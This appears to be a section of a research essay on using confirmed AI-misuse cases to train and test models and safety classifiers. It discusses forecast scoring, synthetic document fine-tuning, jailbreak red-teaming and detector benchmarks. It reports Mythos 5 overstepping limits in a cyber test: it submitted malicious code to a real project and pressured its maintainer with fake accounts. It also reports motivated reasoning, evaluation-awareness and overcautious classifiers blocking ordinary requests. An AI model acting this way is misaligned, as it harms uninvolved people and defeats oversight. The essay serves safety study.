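A developer can give a classifier the account's history along with the conversation, including earlier flags and links to other accounts. The model that answers the user usually receives only the current conversation. Jason Van der Schyff of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute thinks GTG-1002 exploited this weakness. In Homeland Security News Wire's *AI-enabled Intrusions* (2025), he points out that models keep no memory between sessions, so attackers could hide their purpose by splitting the work into small, harmless-looking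 queries. If investigators label one of those queries "misuse" because of what the account did elsewhere, a classifier with the account history can learn the reason for the label. Training the model on the same label without that history pushes it towards refusing harmless requests.

Engineers can also change a classifier's threshold without retraining anything. A general model's tendency to refuse is spread across its weights, so changing it takes more training. Engineers can also leave a classifier out. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Mythos 5 ships without the safety classifiers built into Fable 5, the more widely available model.

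Behaviour training can change more than the developer intended. *Social Priors* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers fine-tuned models on insecure code, or on harmless tricks for earning a high score without doing the task properly, and the models became broadly misaligned. Nobody appears to have run the same test with refusals from confirmed misuse cases. The best argument for behaviour training is also that its effects extend beyond the training examples. After training a model on romance scams, a developer would like it to be careful with a fraud that no investigator has seen, and to stay careful when no classifier is running.

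### Refusals as target answers

The most direct way to train the model on a confirmed case is to give it the answer it should have produced. Google Threat Intelligence Group described a suitable example in November 2025. Russian state hackers were using malware called PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine, and it obtained its Windows commands from an AI model while it ran. One of its prompts asked for a list of commands that would copy office, PDF and text files from the user's folders into another folder. The prompts went to an open model, not to Gemini, but suppose that a developer found this one in its own logs and confirmed its purpose. Engineers could then train on it as follows:

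1. They take the conversation up to the point where the model complied.
2. They replace the model's answer with a refusal, or with an answer that gives only the safe part.
3. They add similar requests from legitimate users, with helpful answers.
4. They train the model to produce these target answers.

In the last step, the loss is the sum of −ln *P* over the words of the target answer, where *P* is the probability the model gives each word after the conversation and the preceding words. The loss falls as the refusal becomes more probable, whatever the reason for refusing. For instance, the PROMPTSTEAL prompt names a particular destination folder, so a model could reach a low loss by refusing whenever that name appears, without connecting the request to theft.

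Google's PROMPTFLUX case shows one advantage of changing the model itself. The malware sent its requests to a Gemini model name ending in "-latest", which always leads to the newest stable release. A retrained release could therefore start refusing those requests without anyone finding the infected computers. Google has not published refusal rates from before and after it strengthened the model, or figures on how the change affected honest programmers.

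### Forecasts scored against later findings

A forecast lets the model express doubt, which a refusal does not. Engineers ask the model how likely a request is to turn out to be misuse, wait for the investigators' findings, and score the answer. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

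Brier score = (*o* − *p*)².

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes.

Suppose the true probability is *q*. The expected score is then

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The forecaster cannot change *q*(1 − *q*), and (*p* − *q*)² is smallest when *p* = *q*, so the best strategy is to report the true probability, or the closest estimate the evidence allows. Scoring rules with this property are called "strictly proper". Cross-entropy is also strictly proper.

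Not every reasonable-looking score has it. If the true probability is 30%, the plain difference between forecast and outcome rewards a forecast of zero:

| Forecast | Expected Brier score | Expected plain difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

A reward of one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one is no better. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that models trained this way will be overconfident, because the reward depends only on accuracy.

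#### Experiments with news events

*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained the open model Qwen3-32B on 5,120 yes-or-no questions about news events. For each question, the model received only information from before a cutoff date. It reasoned through the question four times and gave a probability each time. A separate model with access to later articles determined what had happened. Training scored each attempt with a logarithmic score, which is also strictly proper, and strengthened the attempts that scored above the average of the four.

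The researchers tested the model on 293 questions written by people for the forecasting site Metaculus. Before training, its Brier score was 0.247, barely better than always answering 50%. Training improved the score to 0.179, while a model seven times larger scored 0.211 without this training. The average gap between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies fell from about 22 percentage points to 10.

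In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 1,028 events from the betting site Polymarket. The model searched for its own evidence and forecast the same event on several dates. Its score improved from 0.731 to 0.626 on a version of the Brier score for questions with several possible answers, where lower is better and spreading the probability evenly gives 0.771.

Ye and colleagues also found that a common step in this kind of training can distort the model's probabilities. After subtracting the group's average score from each attempt's score, many engineers divide the result by the spread of the scores. When the attempts nearly agree on a yes-or-no question, this division makes every "yes" outcome push the forecast up by the same amount and every "no" outcome push it down by the same amount. If 30 of 100 similar requests are confirmed as misuse, the 70 pushes down outweigh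 the 30 pushes up however low the forecast already is, so the forecast falls towards zero. Without the division, the pushes up grow stronger as the forecast falls, and it settles at 30%. In their experiments, the division worsened the probabilities but hardly changed how often the model's top answer was right, so a developer who checked only accuracy could miss the problem.

Other teams have reported similar gains. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) used more than 2,100 Polymarket questions and improved calibration by 30–40%. *FutureWorld* (2026) trained on live questions for eight consecutive days, and accuracy generally rose from day to day.

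This is good evidence that models can learn calibrated probabilities from outcomes. But misuse differs from news events in two ways. Turtel and colleagues discarded questions whose outcomes they could not establish with high confidence. A developer that discarded every account without a clear finding would keep only accounts that investigators had examined, and that kind of selection made the heart-disease models rank patients backwards. Also, a high misuse forecast may prompt an investigation, which makes confirmation more likely, whereas a forecast about an election does not change the result.

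### Learning to predict confirmation

Even a perfectly trained forecaster learns only to predict the outcome that engineers record. Suppose that 50% of a certain kind of request is misuse and that investigators confirm one in ten instances of misuse. If engineers record every unconfirmed request as "no", the probability of a "yes" is

0.50 × 0.10 = 0.05.

The model therefore learns to answer 5%. The true probability of misuse is 50%, but a model that answered 50% would have a worse expected Brier score (0.25) than one that answered 5% (0.0475), so training would eliminate the more accurate belief.

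A confirmed case does not prove the forecast wrong. Xu et al. (2026) point out in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that a probability can be calibrated only across many events, so events forecast at 5% should happen about one time in 20.

The damage depends partly on the wording of the question. The correct answer to "Will investigators confirm this as misuse within a year?" is 5%. If engineers instead ask "Is this misuse?" and score the answers against the same records, they train the model to give a false answer. The model may then rely on that answer when it decides whether to help. Under the earlier rule for weighing severity against frequency, the harm prevented would have to be 19 times as large to justify refusal at 5% as at 50%.

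A developer that knows the detection propensity is 0.1 can divide the model's 5% by it to recover the true figure of 50%. This corrects the number the model reports but not the behaviour it has already learned. A better approach is to train the model on random audits and ask it, "If investigators examined this account thoroughly, would they find misuse?" Its answer would then be close to 50%, if the investigators can recognise this kind of misuse.

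### Case descriptions as training text

Engineers can also teach the model about a case by having it read about the case, much as it learned about the world from books and websites. Researchers call this synthetic document fine-tuning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) lays out the steps:

1. The researchers write down the key facts they want the model to learn.
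2. For each fact, a language model lists 75 types of document, such as a blog post or an academic paper.
3. It produces 40 ideas for each type, and then between one and ten documents for each idea.
4. The researchers train the model to predict the text of these documents, going through the collection once.

One fact therefore yields between 3,000 and 30,000 documents. For PROMPTSTEAL, these might include a news report about the attack, a lecture for security staff and a textbook passage on how malware gathers files before sending them out. None would need to contain a real user's conversation. They could also include what investigators were unsure of, which a refusal cannot do.

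Beliefs taught this way can be fairly firm. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained 25 models on one fact each, using 10,000 documents per fact, and found that they held to their facts better over several turns of argument than models given the facts in a prompt. That would be useful against attackers who keep rewording a request. But the method can also teach false facts, so if an investigator made a mistake, the model would hold firmly to that too.

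It is less clear that such beliefs change behaviour. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) gave models documents that described reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task) as acceptable. They hoped this would stop models that later learned to reward-hack from seeing themselves as bad actors and misbehaving in other ways. The models did describe reward hacking favourably, but they still became broadly misaligned once later training had taught them to do it. Instructions during that later training that called reward hacking acceptable did prevent the problem.

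Jose and Stastny conclude that documents steer models predictably when they add a new association, but do not easily override an existing one. A developer could therefore expect documents to work better for teaching the model about an unfamiliar criminal technique than for changing how readily it generally trusts someone who mentions a hacking contest.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) trained models on documents describing what various authorities reward, using about 4,600 documents per belief. The researchers excluded descriptions of AI models acting on those rewards, because a trained model might simply have imitated them. Similarly, if a model refused after training on case descriptions full of AI models refusing criminals, engineers could not tell whether it had understood the crime or copied the refusals.

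### Facts about a request and judgements about harm

Forecasts and case descriptions mostly teach a model situational beliefs, which are its estimates of facts about its circumstances, such as who is asking and what the answer will be used for. To decide what to do, the model also needs evaluative beliefs, which are its judgements of whether an action or outcome is good, bad or harmful.

The records of the Chinese dating-app operation can show that Claude's messages went to real people who were talking to invented personas, but the judgement that deceiving those people was wrong has to come from the developer's usage policy or from ethics. Because almost everyone condemns fraud, engineers can move from the fact to the judgement without noticing.

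The step is easier to see in political cases, such as the Chinese campaign that blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. Three readers could agree on every fact and still judge the campaign differently. One may object to the false identities and another to foreign interference in any form, while a third may think that true information about electricity prices helps the public, whoever posts it. If engineers label the comments "harmful" without saying which feature makes them so, a model could learn that criticism of data centres is harmful and become less willing to help a resident write to the local council.

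Once people agree on a standard, facts help them apply it. Someone who already thinks it is bad to lose one's savings can learn from bank records how much each scam cost its victims. Case files can therefore improve a model's estimates of severity, but they cannot supply the standard for judging it.

Engineers can use case files to teach the model what an operation did and, separately, use the usage policy to teach it how to respond. If the developer later allows a kind of political work it used to forbid, it can change the model's response without teaching the model anything false about past operations.

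### Calling an attack harmful and attacking anyway

A model may understand its situation and judge correctly what is right, yet still behave badly. The best evidence comes from *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), published in October by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In July, the institute had given Mythos 5 a hacking challenge on a simulated network with real internet access. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. The cyber safeguards that Anthropic uses for general-release models were off.

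The institute's technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. On long tasks, software periodically condenses a model's earlier work into a summary, from which the model continues. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person or that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue, with simulated tools so it could do no damage, or asked it about the situation.

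When given about four of the factual statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When given all 16, it still attacked in all 25 runs, counting preparation for an attack as attacking. When the researchers also added a direct instruction, in a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25.

Six of the seven models in the comparison frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. Mythos 5 was the worst case. The seventh model, Opus 5.5, did not attack. The gap between what the models said and what they did depends partly on the question, since only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 clearly attacked where they also said that the maintainer was real.

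The models may have believed the attack was harmful and carried it out anyway. But Mythos 5 often reasoned during the task that its target was simulated, so it may have acted on one belief while hacking and given another when questioned. It reasoned poorly, often taking a file of instructions for Claude as a sign that an AI agent ran the project, though many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found in the models' answers favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task, but they couldn't confirm this without access to the training process.

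Better information might have helped more in four earlier incidents that Anthropic investigated. In those incidents, testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access.

The institute's experiments all involved hacking challenges, and they studied a model that chose a harmful method by itself, which differs from helping a criminal with a request. The result should still worry anyone who plans to train on confirmed cases, because forecasting questions and case descriptions could teach a model to give good answers about misuse without changing what it does 100 steps into a task. GTG-1002's largely autonomous campaign was a task of that length. A developer therefore needs training examples in which the model stops partway through long tasks, and has to measure the model's actions as well as its answers.

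### Real conversations and artificial tests

Confirmed cases involve people who were really trying to misuse a model, so they may be more realistic than invented scenarios. This realism matters more as models get better at recognising tests. If a model behaves well only when a prompt looks like a test, training on obvious tests may improve its ability to recognise them instead of its behaviour.

Järviniemi and colleagues ran into this problem when they put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs and considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2%. Newer Anthropic models attacked far less often, but they also suspected an alignment test much more often, so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement was real. GPT-6 Astra attacked in 32% of runs and stated that its tool results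 were fabricated in 89%. The rates of suspicion include only what the models wrote down in their reasoning.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built artificial scenarios that models could not reliably tell from real deployment data. Models can also mistake real work for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that a model reasoned about being in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic, although the work was real.

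Real conversations probably help most where the model gives a single answer, because engineers can present the attacker's actual words and train the next reply without simulating anything. In a longer exchange, the record contains an older model's replies and the attacker's reactions to them. If the new model refuses at the third message, nobody knows what the attacker would have typed next, so engineers have to simulate the rest. For tasks with tools, they also have to simulate the websites and computers that the model tries to reach. Järviniemi and colleagues started from the transcript of a real attack but still left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of it because the model so often suspected a simulation.

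## Confirmed cases beside other sources of labels, and their use as tests

Developers can get labels without waiting for investigators, and each source of labels is suited to answering a different question. They can have people or AI models grade requests against the usage policy, or generate artificial examples from written rules. They can also pay outsiders to attack their safeguards (red-teaming), or collect reports from victims and the police.

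| Source | Question its label answers | Cost | Coverage | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cases | Did investigators conclude that this operation misused the model? | Days to months of work per case | Misuse that a monitor or a tip pointed to | Ordinary requests get the operation's label |
| Human graders | Does this person think the text breaks the policy? | Moderate, and slow | Any text the developer may show them | Disagreement over subtle cases |
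| AI graders | Does this model think the text breaks the policy? | Often under a dollar per 1,000 requests | Potentially all traffic | A steady lean towards flagging too much or too little |
| Synthetic examples | Which rule was this example meant to illustrate? | Low once the rules exist | Everything in the rules, including misuse nobody has seen | Unrealistic wording, and gaps in the rules |
| Red-teaming | Can a skilled person get past this safeguard? | Prizes and staff time | Attacks on the chosen questions | Testers aim for the prize |
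| Victims and police | Did someone notice harm and report it? | Cheap to receive, expensive to match to conversations | Harm that people notice | Late reports that seldom identify the AI model |

Human graders struggle most with subtle cases. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* reports only moderate agreement among people judging implicitly toxic statements. AI graders are cheaper, but they can share a bias, which a majority vote among them would not correct. According to the survey, some older models, such as Flan-T5, flagged too little abuse, while GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2-Chat flagged too much, perhaps because their safety training had made them cautious.

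Synthetic examples can carry traces of the model that wrote them. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tests misuse detectors partly on synthetic examples written by an uncensored Mistral model. A small Mistral model came first, with a score of about 97%. When the researchers had another model paraphrase the synthetic examples, the small Mistral model's score fell to 94%, while the other detectors' scores barely changed. A classifier trained on synthetic misuse could likewise learn to recognise the generator's style, which real criminals don't share.

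Red-teaming labels depend on what attackers could already do without the model. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks that unlock hacking abilities, and illustrates it with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw discovered in 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw that December would have been rated severe if no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would be rated zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

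### Training data written from rules

The strongest alternative to training on confirmed cases is Anthropic's method for blocking jailbreaks, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Constitutional Classifiers*. It needs no real case of misuse. Engineers write a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content to block and to allow. For chemical weapons, they block help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals, and allow high-school chemistry and lists of common medicines. They then build the training data:

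1. A model without safety training writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Other models paraphrase and translate these examples, and the engineers add known jailbreaks to some of them.
3. A model invents further attacks from descriptions of known techniques.
4. The engineers add harmless text from contractors, not from users' conversations.

They train one classifier to check requests and another to check answers. After each word fragment, the second estimates whether the whole answer will be harmful, so it can stop an answer partway through.

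The researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten weapons questions, and Anthropic paid out $95,000. None of their 113 reports showed answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. But the prototype would also have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

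On a sample of the testers' queries, attacks succeeded 14% of the time against a model with only ordinary safety training, and 0.5% of the time with the classifiers added. The 14% figure is low partly because testers had often changed the meaning of a question to get it past the classifiers. An improved version did even better on these queries while refusing about 1.7% of traffic, but no tester had specifically targeted it.

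The researchers also built a version for chemical weapons and tested it on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques missing from its training examples. The model blocked 95% of them with the classifiers and 14% without them. This version caused few extra refusals but needed 23.7% more computing power.

The 2026 successor greatly reduced that cost. Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs:

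| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Live traffic refused | Serious weaknesses per million test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| A cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| A probe, then a classifier combined with the probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

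The saving is large, but the gain in robustness is less certain because the last figure is based on a single weakness and the testers' questions and prizes changed between designs.

#### What the rules leave out

Red-team results partly measure how well testers exploit the scoring, whereas criminals aren't scored and need answers that work. In the 2025 trial, the most successful testers mostly got around the automatic grader instead of the classifiers. Some reworded a question about a toxin until it seemed to be about an ordinary protein, and others produced very long answers that scored points for their length.

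Rules also cover only what their authors thought of. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* argues that any written specification of harm is incomplete, so benchmark results probably overstate real safety. Even a complete set of rules may not show whether a particular request is allowed. Anthropic's cybersecurity rules for Fable 5 list debugging as a benign use and debugging malware as a prohibited one. The ScopeCreep developer's question about a failing HTTPS request could fall under either rule, depending on what the program was for.

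Developers can respond to this uncertainty by blocking more requests. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably benign, and it made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that even the question "What is protein?" sent its author to a weaker model, though Fable 5 soon answered the question normally.

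### Specialised detectors and general models

A developer also has to decide what kind of model to train on its labels. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compared five specialised detectors with general models simply asked whether a prompt was harmful. GPT-4 caught about 87% of harmful prompts, whether or not they contained a jailbreak, and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless ones. LLM Guard, a specialised detector, caught about 80% of jailbreaks but almost none of the harmful questions asked directly. It seems to have learned what jailbreaks look like but not what makes a request harmful.

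The title refers to the "bitter lesson" in AI research, that general methods backed by more computing power tend to beat specialised ones. The evidence for it here is limited because GPT-4 had helped label the test prompts, which may have favoured that model, and because the researchers had no access to Anthropic's classifiers.

Mariaccia and Waibl ran a larger test in 2026, of 33 systems, and the results were more mixed. On plainly harmful requests, the best specialised detectors matched the best general models, and specialised detectors were typically about five times faster. Qwen3Guard caught 94.9% of harmful requests and flagged none of the 300 harmless ones. General models handled jailbreaks better. When a harmless request was written in the form of a jailbreak, the median specialised detector flagged it 50.4% of the time, compared with 14.2% for the median general model.

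A small detector trained on confirmed cases that include attackers who pretended to be in a hacking contest may learn to flag the contest story, just as these detectors flagged the form of a jailbreak. A more capable general model may reduce this problem. Waibl and colleagues found that newer or larger models mostly raised fewer false alarms, though they seldom caught more attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 14.4% of the harmless jailbreak-style prompts, down from 25.6% for Sonnet 4.5, while its detection rate rose by about one percentage point.

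Engineers can also fine-tune a general model as a classifier. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, did this with artificial conversations about hacking. They generated 53,333 conversations from written rules and kept 46,623 after a stronger model had checked them. The training did not measurably reduce the model's general abilities, but it led to two kinds of mistake:

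- In "overflowing", the classifier applied its training too broadly. Asked only whether a conversation involved a cyberattack, it also flagged chemical weapons and misinformation.
- In "sticking", it ignored a new question. Asked whether the user was French, it went on answering "yes" to conversations about hacking.

Further training on general instructions largely corrected both mistakes but slightly reduced accuracy. Sticking could lead a classifier trained on confirmed cases to keep enforcing the old usage policy after the developer changes it.

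### Holding confirmed cases back as a test

Neither comparison of detectors used real traffic or multi-turn conversations, so neither shows how the detectors would have handled an operation like ScopeCreep. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) argues that tests built on openly harmful requests don't capture real misuse, which attackers often spread over several conversations. As an example, it cites an attack in Las Vegas in which someone used ChatGPT for help building a device.

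A developer could fill this gap by keeping some confirmed cases out of training and running each new safeguard on them. If the safeguard misses one, nobody can dismiss the test as unrealistic, because a real person did what it missed. Anthropic's five biology cases already work a little like this, because its classifier missed or mostly allowed three of them, which shows the engineers where to look for weaknesses.

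A success is weaker evidence. In the chikungunya case, the classifier blocked a request, which led to the investigation. Counting this case as a success for the same classifier would be circular, because the case might never have entered the test set if the classifier had missed the request.

#### Why 95% can mean 57.5%

Many confirmed cases came to light because an earlier safeguard flagged them. A new safeguard that resembles the old one will do well on these cases and may do badly on the rest. Let *u* be the share of misuse that the earlier safeguards could not detect. If the new safeguard catches 95% of the detectable misuse and 20% of the rest, the share of all misuse that it catches is

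0.95(1 − *u*) + 0.20*u*.

If *u* is one-half, that comes to 0.475 + 0.10, or 57.5%. A test set drawn only from detectable misuse would still show 95%. It would also show 95% if *u* were 10% or 80%, although the true figure would be 87.5% in the first case and 35% in the second.

A low score is therefore more informative than a high one. Confirmed cases are probably easier to catch than other misuse, so a safeguard that catches only 60% of them probably catches less than 60% of all misuse.

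Developers can learn more by reporting a safeguard's results separately for cases that were found in different ways. For example, if monitors found 40 of 50 test cases and outsiders reported the other 10, a safeguard that catches 38 of the first group and four of the second has an overall score of 84%. Its 40% score on the outsider-reported cases is a better guide to how well it catches misuse that monitors overlook, though with only ten cases the 95% confidence interval runs from 12% to 74%.

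#### False alarms and late alarms

A safeguard that flagged every conversation would catch every confirmed case, so the test also needs ordinary traffic. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* compares monitors by how much misuse they catch while flagging at most 10% of harmless conversations. That limit may suit a comparison between monitors, but it would allow 100,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations. A developer should set the limit at the false-alarm rate it could tolerate in practice.

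The benchmark also measures whether an alarm comes at a useful time. In one of its examples, an AI agent drafts a phishing email in message 14, commits to sending it in message 25, and sends the stolen data to the attacker in message 68. An alarm between messages 25 and 68 counts as a success. An alarm at message 1 comes before there is any evidence, and one at message 71 comes after the data have been sent. The best monitors separated harmful from harmless conversations well, but all of them timed their alarms poorly when an attacker had split the task into innocent-looking pieces. A developer that replays a confirmed case should therefore record when the first alarm came, since an alarm after the harm was done would have helped investigators but would not have protected the victim.

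### The cost of holding cases back

One objection to reserving confirmed cases for tests is that there are too few of them. One example of a jailbreak can be enough to block most attacks of the same kind, so each case kept out of training may leave a known method open. If a criminal then reused that method, the developer would have to explain to the victims that it had left the gap open to keep its test results valid.

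This is a good objection to withholding cases from training for years, but a test doesn't require that. When investigators confirm a new case, engineers can run the current safeguard on it, record the result, and then add the case to the training data. They can then test the retrained safeguard on the next case. If investigators confirm 12 unrelated operations in three months, the developer gets 12 test results and can still train on all 12, each after a delay of perhaps a day.

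Piet and colleagues used a similar order in their study of jailbreaks from 2023, retraining their detector each week on its own verdicts about recent prompts and then testing it on later ones. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, retraining reduced the share of jailbreaks the detector missed from 4% to 0.3%. A test on cases from a single date could not have measured that benefit. The researchers say the most accurate test would use AI companies' own traffic, which they could not access because of privacy rules. The companies could run such a test where their terms allow it.

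Testing on later cases has drawbacks too. Each result applies only to the version of the safeguard in use at the time, so 12 results from 12 versions don't add up to a reliable score for the latest one. A returning attacker makes a poor test, because the safeguard was already trained on that attacker's earlier work. Later cases are also no more representative of all misuse than earlier ones.

### Combining the sources

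Developers can use rules to cover a wider range of dangers, including those that nobody has confirmed yet. For example, before Anthropic released a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, it found that people could use the tool to produce more spam. It built new detection methods in advance, including a way to switch the tool off for suspicious accounts.

Confirmed cases can then correct the rules. When a safeguard misses a case, engineers should find out why before retraining it. If the rules don't mention the method, engineers can add it and generate new examples. If the rules cover the method but the classifier missed it, the training examples probably differed too much from what attackers write. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that training data closer to real traffic could improve their classifiers, and rewritten confirmed cases could supply some of it. If the request looked entirely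 innocent, as the HTTPS question did, neither remedy will work, and the classifier needs more information, such as the account's history.

Anthropic already has many parts of such a system, including written policies, AI graders and threat intelligence. Anthropic says in a report on its safeguards for more dangerous models that it also pays people who report universal jailbreaks and hires outside firms to watch forums and black markets for new jailbreaks and stolen credentials. *Building safeguards for Claude* does not mention a held-back set of confirmed cases or a random audit.

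A random audit would measure the detection rate, which the test set does not show. But if one account in 10,000 involved misuse, investigators would have to examine about 400,000 accounts to find 40 cases.
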